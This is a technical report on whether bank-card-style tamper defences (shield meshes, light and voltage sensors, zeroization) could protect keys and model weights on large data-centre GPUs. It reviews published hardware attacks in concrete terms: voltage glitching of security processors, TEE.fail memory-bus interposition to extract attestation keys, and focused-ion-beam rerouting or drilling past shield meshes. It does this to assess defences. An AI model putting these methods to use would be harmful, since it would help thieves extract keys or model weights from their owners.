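# Smartcard-style tamper protection on large GPU dies: what could be built in and what it would cost

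## What do tamper-resistant chips do, and how does a GPU differ from them?

A tamper-resistant chip is designed to keep secrets from someone who physically holds it, such as a thief with a stolen bank card or a pay-TV subscriber with a financial reason to copy their card. Most work on computer security assumes a remote attacker. Makers of tamper-resistant chips assume that the holder will dissolve the packaging, examine the silicon under a microscope and supply the wrong voltage, so they add circuits to detect or hinder such attempts.

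Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large AI models, now hold the same kind of secrets. NVIDIA, the largest supplier, sells its current Rubin generation with "confidential computing", in which the hardware encrypts a customer's data and gives the customer cryptographic proof of what the hardware is running. According to NVIDIA's Vera Rubin datasheet of June 2026, the purpose is to protect proprietary models and training data. The proof depends on identity keys in the root of trust, the part of the chip that also checks the first code the chip runs. Anyone who extracted those keys could forge the proof. The defences used in bank cards could help protect the keys, but a GPU die is hundreds of times larger than a card chip and draws tens of thousands of times the current.

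### Smartcards, secure elements and hardware security modules

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the housing that protects the silicon and connects it to the outside, and it may hold several dies. In a smartcard, the package is a thin module glued into the plastic, and its single die carries a small processor, some memory and the keys. A secure element is any small chip that keeps keys secret from the person holding it, whether it is in a smartcard or another device. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* lists such chips in bank cards, SIMs, transport tickets, pay-TV decoders, printer cartridges and phones.

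Pay-TV drove much of the development of tamper-resistant chips. A broadcaster sends the same scrambled signal to every household and gives subscribers a card that can unscramble it, so one extracted secret is enough to produce any number of clone cards. Kömmerling and Kuhn, in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999), reported that since about 1994 pirates had reverse engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used in European pay-TV, and later in American and Asian systems. The industry had replaced its chips several times by then.

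Banks can revoke a stolen key, and a cardholder gains little by attacking a card for their own account. Kömmerling and Kuhn concluded that banking mostly needs tamper evidence, so that someone notices a theft, whereas pay-TV needs tamper resistance, because compromising a few cards breaks the whole system. Both needs apply to a GPU, since an operator can revoke one package's identity key if its theft is discovered, but nobody can revoke copied model weights.

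The hardware security module (HSM) is larger than a card chip and was first developed for banking. In the 1970s Mikhail Atalla proposed a sealed box to manage bank customers' PINs. According to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, the banks had decided that ordinary operating systems would not keep PINs safe, especially from their own staff. An HSM is a small computer in a metal enclosure, and it deliberately erases its keys when someone opens the enclosure, which is called zeroization. Early models did this with lid switches wired into the power supply of the key memory, so maintenance crews destroyed the keys when they changed the batteries, and the bank's custodians had to load them again. An HSM's battery keeps its sensors running when the mains power is off, whereas a card chip has no battery, so its sensors work only when a reader supplies current.

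### Three classes of physical attack

Engineers sort physical attacks by how far they intrude on the chip.

A non-invasive attack leaves the package intact. In a glitch attack, for example, the attacker briefly drops the supply voltage just as the processor compares a PIN, and the processor skips the comparison. This is a form of fault injection, which means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock, temperature or light exposure until it makes a mistake the attacker can exploit. Other non-invasive attacks only measure the chip's side channels, which are the power use, radiation or timing through which it leaks information. Kömmerling and Kuhn noted that once someone has worked out a non-invasive attack for one type of card, repeating it on another card of that type usually takes seconds, with equipment that can pass for an ordinary card reader.

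In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the chip's package and makes direct contact with the circuit. Kömmerling and Kuhn dissolved the epoxy over the die with fuming nitric acid at about 60 °C, used a laser to open a hole over a single wire, and lowered a tungsten needle with a tip finer than 0.1 µm onto the wire to read its data. The work takes hours or weeks and ruins the packaging. If a needle cannot reach a wire, the attacker can use a focused ion beam (FIB), a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material at sub-micrometre scale. In 1999, a FIB cost less than half a million dollars to buy or a few hundred dollars an hour to rent. A patient attacker could build a needle-probing bench from second-hand parts for under ten thousand dollars.

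Kömmerling and Kuhn used only these two classes. A third class, semi-invasive attacks, came into use a few years later. These attacks open the package but make no electrical contact with the wiring. The standard example is shining a laser pulse on a memory cell to flip its bit. Optical probing, which reads a circuit's signals from laser light reflected off its transistors, is also semi-invasive.

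Pay-TV attackers often began by reverse-engineering a few cards invasively, then used what they learned to design a cheap non-invasive attack on the rest. The price of a single GPU is therefore a weak deterrent, since destroying one may reveal an attack that works on thousands.

### The defences, briefly

NXP, a Dutch maker of card chips, lists about fifteen hardware countermeasures in a public slide deck, among them sensors, shields, an internal clock independent of the card reader, and encryption of the memory and the bus. Those that matter most for a GPU, with two that are not among the hardware items on NXP's list, are these:

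- An active shield is a mesh of wires over the circuit that carries changing signals, so that a cut or rerouted wire trips an alarm.
- A light sensor responds when someone opens the package or aims a laser at the die.
- Voltage and clock detectors raise an alarm when the supply or the timing signal leaves its permitted range, even for a few billionths of a second.
- Dual-rail logic computes each bit on two complementary wires, so that power use does not depend on the data.
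- Zeroization circuits erase the keys once any of the sensors has fired.

Instead of storing a key, some chips rebuild it each time they start from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose random manufacturing variation serves as a fingerprint.

Every sensor on the list can fire by mistake, so designers have to balance false alarms against missed attacks. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* names temperature as the worst problem for HSMs. A module that erases itself when frozen cannot be shipped by ordinary air freight, because the temperature in an aircraft hold can fall to −40 °C. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

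### Inside a data-centre GPU package

The dies in current GPUs are about as large as they can be made. A lithography machine prints a wafer one exposure at a time, and the largest area it can print in one exposure, the reticle limit, is about 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². NVIDIA's Hopper GPU of 2022 was a single die of 814 mm². Its successor, Blackwell, has two dies of similar size in one package. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives the pair a combined area of more than 1,600 mm² and 208 billion transistors, on a 4-nanometre-class process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Tirumala and Wong say the dies were built to the limit because signals travel faster, and with less energy, inside a die than between dies. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, which lowers the yield, the share of manufactured dies that can be sold.

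Rubin keeps the same layout, with two reticle-limited dies that have 336 billion transistors in total, or up to 168 billion per die (NVIDIA, *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture*, 2026). HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 mm². The dies are made on TSMC's 3-nanometre N3P process (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, 2026). Rubin has been shipping in volume since August 2026, and Peterson's *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (2026) lists Oracle, CoreWeave, Crusoe and Google Cloud as already running it. NVIDIA had planned a four-die version, Rubin Ultra, but reportedly dropped it for a dual-GPU design over manufacturing concerns (Shilov, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, 2026). Two large dies per package therefore looks like the layout to plan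 for.

On Blackwell, a link along one edge carries 10 terabytes per second between the two compute dies, enough for software to treat the pair as a single GPU. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory surround the dies. On Rubin, each stack contains twelve memory dies and holds 36 gigabytes, for a total of 288. Rubin also moves some of its input and output circuits onto separate small dies, or chiplets. The dies and memory stacks share an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring between the silicon and the package substrate. TSMC makes Blackwell's interposer with a technique called CoWoS-L, according to the encyclopedia article *Blackwell (microarchitecture)*. The data that an attacker might want therefore crosses several pieces of silicon, and a shield over one compute die would leave the memory stacks and the wires to them uncovered.

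GPUs and card chips also differ in which side of the die faces up, and this matters as much as the difference in size. Every die has a front side, which carries the wiring, and a back side of bare silicon. In the usual card module, the die lies front side up under a blob of epoxy, connected by thin bond wires. Kömmerling and Kuhn's acid therefore took them straight to the top layer of metal, which is where a shield mesh would go. GPU makers use flip-chip mounting instead, with the wiring face down on the interposer and the back side up towards the cooler. An attacker who removes the cooling hardware reaches bare silicon, which is transparent to infrared light, without having to get through the wiring or a mesh. Card chips can also be attacked from the back, and Kömmerling and Kuhn warned in 1999 that tools for reaching transistors that way were about to become much more common.

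On a GPU, the cooling hardware takes up the space where a smartcard maker would put protection. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), the Rubin GPU has a two-part metal lid that spreads the heat, then a film of liquid metal, then a copper cold plate with coolant channels 100 micrometres apart. Gold plating keeps the liquid metal from corroding the surfaces. Any sensor or film added to this stack has to let the heat through.

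GPU packages produce a great deal of heat. Chu and colleagues give 1,000 to 1,400 watts for a Blackwell package and two default settings for Rubin, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. NVIDIA's datasheet uses the lower Rubin figure for one of its systems. Halving these numbers gives at most 500 to 700 watts per Blackwell die and 900 to 1,150 watts per Rubin die. The true values are somewhat lower because the package figures also cover the memory stacks and, on Rubin, the chiplets. A full rack of 72 Rubin packages with their processors and switches has a design power of 227 kilowatts at the highest setting, according to NVIDIA's *DSX MaxLPS Overview*.

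Power reaches the circuit board at 50 volts. Regulators step it down to 12 volts and then, close to the package, to about 1 volt. A Rubin package draws roughly 2,000 watts, which at 1 volt is roughly 2,000 amperes, or around 1,000 per die. The transistors usually run a little below 1 volt, so the current is even higher. The path from the regulators to the transistors is the power delivery network. When thousands of arithmetic units start work at once, the sudden demand causes a brief drop in the die's voltage, called droop. Droop can resemble an attacker's glitch in a detector's voltage readings.

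### What a false alarm costs

A bank card used ten times a day for four years, for one second each time, is powered for about four hours in total, while a GPU that runs around the clock for six years is powered for more than 50,000 hours. If both had a detector with the same rate of false alarms per powered hour, the GPU would have about 13,000 times as many false alarms over its lifetime, and a rack of 72 GPUs would have nearly a million times as many.

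Each alarm would also do more harm on a GPU. The brokerage Bernstein expects a Vera Rubin rack to reach $9.1 million, according to a headline carried in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. That is about $126,000 per GPU, including its share of the processors, switches and cooling. An alarm that only resets the chip interrupts a job spread over many GPUs, which matters to operators. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA now treats the mean time between interruptions as a design target, and that it reworked its health checks because the older ones took a whole node offline for hours. An alarm that permanently destroys the identity keys could leave the package useless for confidential work. Replacing the package would also be slow, because one cold-plate module covers two GPUs, a CPU and their regulators.

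Makers of secure elements publish little about die area or price, so the figures below for those chips are typical orders of magnitude. The limit on electrical current comes from ISO 7816, the standard for contact cards. GPU makers do not usually publish the number of wiring layers, so the range given is typical of leading-edge processes.

| | Secure element | GPU package (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | A few mm² | About 800 mm² per compute die, 1,600 mm² per package, plus chiplets and memory |
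| Power | Milliwatts to tens of milliwatts | At most 900–1,150 W per die; 1,800–2,300 W per package |
| Supply current | At most 30–60 mA, depending on voltage | Around 1,000 A per die; around 2,000 A per package |
| Wiring layers | Two in the cards of the 1990s, a handful now | Roughly 15–20 per die, plus the interposer |
| Exposed face | Usually the front side, under epoxy | The back side, under a lid and cold plate |
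| Price | Under a dollar to a few dollars | About $126,000, including a share of the rack |
| Working life | 3–10 years, almost all of it unpowered | About 5–6 years, powered around the clock |
| Cost of a false alarm | A new card in the post | An interrupted job if the chip resets; possibly the whole package if its keys are gone |

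## Which attacks would a GPU have to withstand, and how is resistance rated?

A data-centre GPU holds cryptographic keys and the weights of the model it is running, both of which are worth stealing. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The keys are a few dozen bytes each and sit in small circuits on the die, while the weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so a thief would try to steal the two in different ways.

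### The keys and the weights

NVIDIA publishes little about how its GPUs handle keys. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together the design of the H100, a Hopper GPU, from driver code, patents and intercepted traffic. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on the die, where only a small security processor, SEC2, can read it. Each time it starts, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses that key to sign reports about its state. During attestation, the customer's software requests a report, checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates, and compares the measurements with a list of approved firmware before sending any data.

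The CPU and GPU also agree on a master secret and derive session keys from it. The H100 uses 44 of these keys, 32 of which protect bulk copies between the two processors.

The weights are stored unencrypted in the high-bandwidth memory, and the GPU copies portions of them into on-die memory (SRAM caches) and registers as it computes. The H100's largest cache holds 50 megabytes and its main memory 80 gigabytes, so an attacker who read the entire cache at one instant would get less than a thousandth of what the memory holds. An attacker could get far more of the weights from the memory stacks, which are inside the package but outside the compute die.

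| Secret | Where it sits | What a thief gains | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Fuses on the GPU die | The ability to pose as that GPU | Until NVIDIA revokes it |
| Attestation key | GPU security processor, rebuilt at each start | False reports for one firmware version | Until verifiers reject that firmware or NVIDIA revokes the identity |
| Session keys | GPU security processors and copy engines, and the CPU | Data crossing between CPU and GPU | One session, plus any traffic recorded during it |
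| Memory-encryption key | The CPU's memory controller (the H100 has none for its own memory) | The customer's data in the server's main memory | While the customer's virtual machine runs |
| Model weights | High-bandwidth memory, with small portions in caches and registers | The model itself | Until better models make it worthless |

### A model split over 72 GPUs

RAND, an American research institute, warned in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that someone who has the weights faces few barriers to misusing the model. Nobody can revoke a stolen copy, so a single successful extraction permanently ends the owner's control over the weights. The owner is partly protected because large models do not fit on one GPU.

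A model's weights could plausibly occupy 3.6 terabytes, since RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights already ran to terabytes. Spread evenly over a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, they would take up 50 of the 288 gigabytes available on each. A thief who opened one package and read all its memory would get 1.4% of the model. If the owner has divided every large matrix into 72 strips, as is common, that share is close to useless by itself.

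The thief has to open all 72 packages to collect the rest, and those packages cost about $9.1 million at the rack price given earlier. Some attempts will fail. If half destroy the package before the thief gets anything from it, the thief should expect to use up 144 packages, or about $18 million of hardware, and needs access to other racks running the same model to replace the lost shares. The memory also loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the thief has to work on running machines, and their operator is likely to notice GPUs disappearing.

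All of this assumes that opening one GPU reveals only what that GPU holds. If the owner instead encrypts the whole model under one key and gives every GPU that key to decrypt its own share, an attacker can extract the key from one opened package and use it to decrypt a copy of the whole model taken from a disk or the network. The attacker's hardware cost then falls from $18 million to about $126,000.

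A stolen identity key can have the same effect. The thief writes a program that poses as the genuine GPU, passes attestation and receives whatever the owner sends. If the owner's software does not check that all 72 identities are different, the thief could use one key to fake an entire rack. The software can check with NVIDIA's online service whether a key is still valid, but NVIDIA can revoke a key only after someone has noticed the theft.

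The CPU needs the same scrutiny because, in NVIDIA's design as Gu and colleagues describe it, a protected virtual machine on the CPU holds the customer's code and data before any of it goes to the GPU. Depending on how the owner loads the model, a CPU may handle the whole model even when no single GPU does.

### The attacker to plan for

A cost of $18 million would deter most criminals, but perhaps not a government. RAND defines five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers each level should stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees. A system at Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

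*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for this level, developed with the help of security staff from AI companies. It describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published research, who spend years on the operation with up to $1 billion. The 144 packages would cost less than 2% of that budget. RAND adds that a defender can learn little about such opponents from the price of an attack, because they reuse capabilities they have already paid for. For example, an intelligence service that owns a focused ion beam does not have to buy another one for each target.

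Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that measures meant for criminals and insiders would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

In either case, the site's security would also protect the chip. The draft standard places the machines that hold weights in guarded buildings, on a network with no outside connection, and lets only highly vetted staff enter without an escort. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* likewise proposes purpose-built sites for running models. With these protections in place, tamper resistance in the GPU matters mostly against an insider or an intruder who has got past the guards. It matters more when the GPU runs in a building that the model's owner does not control.

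Even inside such a building, Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the compute cores, the accelerator's memory and the root of trust. They leave the choice of mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment. Protecting all of these areas on a GPU means covering nearly the whole package, which is much more than smartcard-style protection for a few keys.

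### What confidential computing covers

In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises to keep models confidential and intact on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, and on Rubin across a whole rack. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell. The CPU encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the cloud operator's software never has. The hardware also encrypts traffic over PCIe, which connects the CPU to the GPU, and NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

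The H100's confidential computing is designed to withstand a cloud operator, or someone who has taken over the operator's machines. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) lists what this attacker is assumed to be able to do: control the server's operating system, record and alter PCIe traffic, load different firmware onto the GPU, or remove the GPU from its slot. The list excludes opening the package and probing the connections inside it. According to the paper, this exclusion explains why the H100 protects its high-bandwidth memory only with access control. A firewall blocks requests from the host, but the data crosses the interposer unencrypted.

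The reason for the exclusion is that the dense packaging makes probing difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. That is a fair judgment for a dishonest technician who has only an afternoon. It is much weaker for the SL5 attacker, because chip makers' failure-analysis laboratories routinely open flip-chip packages and a state can develop or hire the same skills.

Judging by the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, the H100 protects against tapping an external link but not against opening the package. Descriptions of the product can blur this limit, as when *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) includes physical attacks among the threats that the H100 counters.

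CPU makers draw a similar line, and in October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack that falls outside it. *TEE.fail* uses a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots to record the encrypted traffic. Current server CPUs encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so patterns in the traffic leak information about secrets. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD machines, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines. They also showed that an attacker with stolen attestation keys can defeat NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protection. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on credentials that rely on attestation, concludes that extracting keys in this way "completely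 invalidates attestation guarantees".

AMD and Intel (2025) both continued to treat physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for this reason. A real fix would need a different memory-encryption engine inside the CPU. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for one unrealistic and notes that Intel dropped an earlier design that resisted this kind of attack, partly because it was slow.

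The attack did not require opening a GPU. A perfect shield over the GPU die would have made no difference, because the GPU's protection depended on a CPU that could no longer prove its identity. The device would not work on a GPU's high-bandwidth memory, which is sealed in the package and has no slot for it.

### Voltage glitches on large processors

Other researchers have directly attacked the small security processors inside large chips by disturbing the supply voltage. Two attacks from 2021 are most relevant to GPUs.

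*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes an attack on the Tegra X2, an NVIDIA chip that combines CPU cores with a small GPU and has been used in Tesla's driver-assistance computer and Mercedes infotainment systems. The researchers bypassed its boot security, ran their own code at the highest privilege level, and extracted the first-stage boot code and keys that decrypt later stages. They give no total price but call the equipment cheap and readily available. Once tuned, the attack worked in less than ten seconds.

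NVIDIA reproduced the result and told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. For boards already in use, it suggested epoxy and metal shielding to keep attackers away from the supply lines. The researchers pointed out that smartcard makers had hardened their chips against such attacks twenty years earlier. They accepted that a large chip is harder to protect because it has several supply voltages and draws more power.

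*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) demonstrates an attack on the AMD Secure Processor, the root of trust in AMD's server CPUs. The attack used a $30 microcontroller board and a $12 programmer, and it worked on all three generations of server CPU that then supported AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines. An attacker could install their own security firmware, decrypt a customer's memory and extract the keys that sign attestation reports.

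An attacker could use the stolen keys against customers on machines the attacker had never touched, by posing as a trustworthy destination when a cloud operator moved a virtual machine between servers. AMD had tried to limit such damage by tying each signing key to a firmware version, so that an update would make a stolen key useless. But Buhren and Krachenfels extracted the seed from which the processor derives the key for every version, past or future. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a later attack chain that obtains the same kind of seed on one of those generations using software alone, so physical defences would not have stopped it.

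AMD's server CPUs have several dies in a package and draw hundreds of watts, but their size did not protect them, because the attackers only had to make one small core misbehave at the right moment. On a GPU, the corresponding targets would be SEC2 and the other security processors that start the chip. Neither team tested a data-centre GPU, so the results show that the approach works on large chips but do not establish that it would work on Rubin.

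### How laboratories score an attack

The smartcard industry has a points system for comparing attacks as different as a $42 one and one that needs a focused ion beam. The system is part of the Common Criteria, an international standard under which licensed laboratories evaluate security products. For smartcards, the evaluators attack the chip themselves and score each attack on the time it takes, the expertise and inside knowledge it requires, the number of samples it uses up and the equipment it needs. They add points if they needed special samples with some protections switched off.

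Evaluators score every attack twice, once for working it out and once for repeating it on another chip, and add the two scores. A chip qualifies for the highest resistance rating if every workable attack the laboratory can find has a total of at least 31. If the lowest total is 16 to 20, the chip earns only the "basic" rating, and if it is below 16, the chip earns no rating.

The table shows how two attacks score under the long-standing smartcard points system. The first resembles the AMD glitch, and its score assumes that an expert took more than a month to develop it. The second is hypothetical: an expert uses a focused ion beam to reach a key and needs up to a month for each chip. Both scores are illustrative and do not come from a laboratory.

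| Factor | Glitch: working it out | Glitch: repeating it | Ion beam: working it out | Ion beam: repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 6 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under ten: 0 | Under ten: 0 | Under ten: 0 | Under ten: 0 |
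| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | Bespoke: 5 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Subtotal | 11 | 7 | 15 | 16 |
| **Total** | | **18** | | **31** |

The glitch attack scores 18, far below what a maker of bank-card chips aims for. The ion-beam attack scores 31, just enough for the top rating. If an expert learned to repeat it in under a week, the score would drop to 29 and the chip would lose that rating. A certificate therefore reflects the attacks known at the time of the evaluation, and evaluators reassess chips as techniques improve.

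The United States and Canada certify cryptographic equipment under a different standard, FIPS 140-3, which sets four levels of physical security. At level 3, a single chip needs a hard, opaque coating or enclosure that is likely to wreck the chip if an attacker removes it. The chip must also handle temperatures and voltages outside its normal range safely. A larger device with a removable cover must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens the cover. At level 4, a larger device needs an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers erasure. Level 4 also adds protection against deliberately induced faults. HSM makers use this scale to describe their products.

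A FIPS laboratory mainly checks that a product has the required features and that they work, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory tries to defeat the product and records the effort. In both schemes, the manufacturer decides what the certified product includes. A GPU maker could seek a certificate for the key-holding circuits alone, and a buyer who saw only the certificate's headline might assume it also covered the weights.

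*Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)* (Banerjee, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) explains how to show that a new tamper sensor works, which neither scheme does. It is written for researchers who submit papers to the leading conference on chip circuits. A paper should name the attack that the sensor is meant to detect and show measurements of it. Researchers should either test all the attacker's options, such as every laser position or clock-pulse pattern, or work out the worst case, assuming an attacker who knows the design and is trying to evade it. They should also consider attacks on the sensor itself, because someone who can set it off at will can keep the chip out of service.

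Banerjee and colleagues point out that a failed attack does not show that a side-channel defence works if the attack was poor, and the same is true of sensors. Their remedy is to run the same attack with the defence switched off and confirm that it succeeds.

### Why nobody has rated a GPU this way

No data-centre GPU is publicly known to have a smartcard-style Common Criteria score for resisting physical attacks, or a FIPS 140-3 physical security rating of level 3 or 4. A certificate for an individual component would not cover the whole GPU. Islam and colleagues found that the field lacks a standardised platform for checking the security of GPUs and other AI accelerators, because most existing tools test performance and general correctness. Testers who attack finished chips rely heavily on their own experience, which makes results hard to compare.

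A thorough laser sweep of a GPU die is slow because the die is so large. Suppose a laboratory tests the light sensors by moving a laser across the back of the chip in steps of 10 micrometres, spending one second at each position. A 4 mm² card chip has 40,000 positions, so the sweep takes about 11 hours. An 800 mm² GPU die has eight million, so it takes 93 days, and a Rubin package has two such dies. The laboratory must repeat the whole sweep for each further setting of pulse strength or timing.

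A GPU die would also have many more sensors to check. If the card chip had 20 light sensors, the same density on the GPU die would mean 4,000. Each sensor would have to raise false alarms 200 times less often to keep the whole die's false-alarm rate no higher than the card chip's. A laboratory would need a very long test, or very many sensors, to confirm a rate that low.

A GPU is also harder to set up for testing than a smartcard. A smartcard chip runs from a desktop reader, but a GPU package needs around 2,000 amperes and liquid cooling to run at full load, and the cooling hardware covers the face that the laser has to reach. A laboratory could remove the cold plate and run the GPU at low power, but sensors that behave well at low power may behave differently when thousands of arithmetic units switch on together.

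Smartcard laboratories expect to destroy chips, and a hundred smartcard chips cost a few hundred dollars at most. A hundred GPU packages cost $12.6 million at the rack-share price. The points system was designed for cheap chips and counts only the number of samples, so an attacker who uses up nine GPUs, worth more than $1.1 million, scores zero for samples. A scale for GPUs would have to count the cost of the samples as well as their number, though it should probably not award many points for either against the SL5 attacker.

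## Could an active shield mesh cover a GPU die?

An active shield is a mesh of wires in a chip's upper metal layers that anyone drilling down to the circuit from the front has to get past. With wires one micrometre apart, a 4 mm² card chip needs about four metres of wire. A GPU die at the reticle limit needs 858 metres, in metal layers that already deliver around 1,000 amperes.

### Passive and active meshes

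The wires of a passive mesh carry no data. A sensor measures an analogue property of the mesh, such as its capacitance or resistance, and raises an alarm when the value leaves a permitted range. The range cannot be narrow, because these properties vary from chip to chip and with temperature. *Random Active Shield* (Briais, Cioranesco et al., 2012) notes that an attacker can defeat a passive mesh by keeping the measured value within this range.

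Long wires make it much easier to bypass a mesh undetected. Suppose an attacker cuts a mesh wire and repairs it with a detour that adds 20 µm. On a 650 µm wire, the detour raises the capacitance by about 3%, which a good sensor might detect. On a wire that runs the full 33 mm of a GPU die, the change is 0.06%, far less than the normal variation between chips. Measuring resistance would not help much either, since the resistance of copper rises by nearly 20% when a die warms by 50 °C.

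In an active mesh, a circuit sends a pattern of bits through the wires, and a comparator checks what arrives against a copy sent through a lower layer. If someone has cut a wire, the two differ and the chip erases its secrets or stops using them. The comparison is digital, so there is no analogue range to tune. However, as Briais and colleagues point out, this also lets an attacker reroute a wire without matching its original capacitance.

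### How attackers rerouted the early meshes

IOActive's *Infineon / ST Mesh Comparison* (2010) describes the meshes on smartcard chips from two large European makers. Infineon divided the die into five zones and ran four signals through each, repeating every signal on many parallel wires. STMicroelectronics ran a single wire back and forth across the die. The wires between its folds were just grounded, and an attacker could usually cut them without consequence.

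Both layouts were open to rerouting. The attacker finds two points that carry the same signal, joins them with metal deposited by a FIB, and cuts away the wire the new link replaces. The comparator still receives the right bits, but part of the circuit is now uncovered. Christopher Tarnovsky, a chip hacker, used this approach on an Infineon security chip. He rewired the mesh, made contact with the buses underneath and read the firmware, according to *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits* (Wang, Forte and colleagues, 2017).

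The two makers also chose different penalties for tampering. The Infineon chip suffered no permanent damage if powered on with a badly repaired mesh, so an attacker could try again. The ST chip erased its non-volatile memory as soon as the sense wire read 0 with the power on. However, IOActive found that on newer ST chips an attacker could keep the sensor from triggering by holding the wire at 1.

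### Random routing

Rerouting is harder if the attacker cannot tell which wires carry the same signal, so Briais and colleagues proposed a mesh that looks tangled. Their software treats the top two metal layers as a grid of points and finds one closed path that visits every point exactly once, so the mesh has no holes. It starts from a regular zigzag and makes random swaps until the wire runs about equally often in every direction. It then cuts the path into several interleaved segments, each carrying its own random bits.

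The prototype took almost four hours to generate a mesh for 21,000 µm², the area of a small encryption circuit. A GPU die is about 41,000 times larger, so its mesh would take 18 years at the same rate. But the prototype was an unoptimised script, and its developers expected a rewrite to run a hundred times faster. They also suggested joining many small meshes edge to edge, and many computers could generate those in parallel.

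More seriously, the protection depends on keeping the mesh layout secret. Briais and colleagues acknowledge that rerouting is easy once an attacker knows the layout, but they defend the approach by arguing that Common Criteria evaluators award points for the work of identifying the wires. But every GPU of one model comes from the same set of masks, so an attacker who traces the mesh on one die has traced it on all of them.

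### A mesh driven by a cipher

A cipher-driven mesh does not depend on a secret layout. Ngo, Danger and colleagues (2016), in *Cryptographically Secure Shield for Security IPs Protection*, built one from independent lines and SIMON, a compact cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. It works as follows:

1. A sender at one end of the lines and a receiver at the other share a secret key.
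2. For each exchange, the sender uses SIMON to produce fresh bits and puts them on the lines.
3. The receiver works out which bits should arrive and compares them with those that do.
4. Any difference raises the alarm.

An attacker who cuts a line and drives the far end has to supply the right bit in each exchange. Without the key, the attacker has a one-in-two chance of guessing each bit, so the probability of escaping detection after *m* exchanges is 1/2^*m*, or about one in a million after 20. Joining two lines does not work either, because they carry independent bits.

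The cipher also addresses an objection that Wang and colleagues raised in 2017, that an attacker can reverse-engineer a small, simple pattern generator and feed the mesh an identical pattern from outside the chip. They expected a cryptographically secure generator to take up a lot of area. Ngo and colleagues built a version on a 65-nanometre process in which the logic takes 19,394 µm² and the shield draws 7.01 milliwatts. The shield has 640 lines of 650 µm each, all in the top metal layer, and does not protect the back side of the chip.

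The paper gives the shield's area share as 9%, which does not match its own figure of 19,394 µm². If the lines are about 1 µm apart, they cover roughly 0.42 mm², and 19,394 µm² is less than 5% of that. The calculations below use 19,394 µm².

Even with a cipher, an attacker can build a detour around the intended hole before cutting the original line, so that the genuine bit still arrives correctly. At 1 µm spacing, opening a window 10 µm wide would take about ten such detours. The attacker might also cut the wire that carries the alarm, so the comparator and the alarm circuit need to be under the mesh too.

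### Drilling between the wires

An attacker may not need to edit the mesh, because the comparator won't detect a hole that a FIB drills between the shield wires. *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Antiprobing Solutions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best FIBs can drill holes about 10 times as deep as they are wide (an aspect ratio of 10), so they can reach a wire 8 µm down through a hole 0.8 µm wide.

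The top layer, where makers usually put the mesh, is the worst place to stop this attack because its wires are the widest and farthest apart. Gao, Wang and colleagues calculated in *iPROBE V2* what aspect ratio a FIB would need to get past a shield in each layer of a nine-layer, 32-nanometre process. For a target in the lowest layer, a shield in the top layer stops only FIBs with an aspect ratio up to 3.3. A shield in layer 6 stops those up to 9, and one in layer 4 stops those up to 13.

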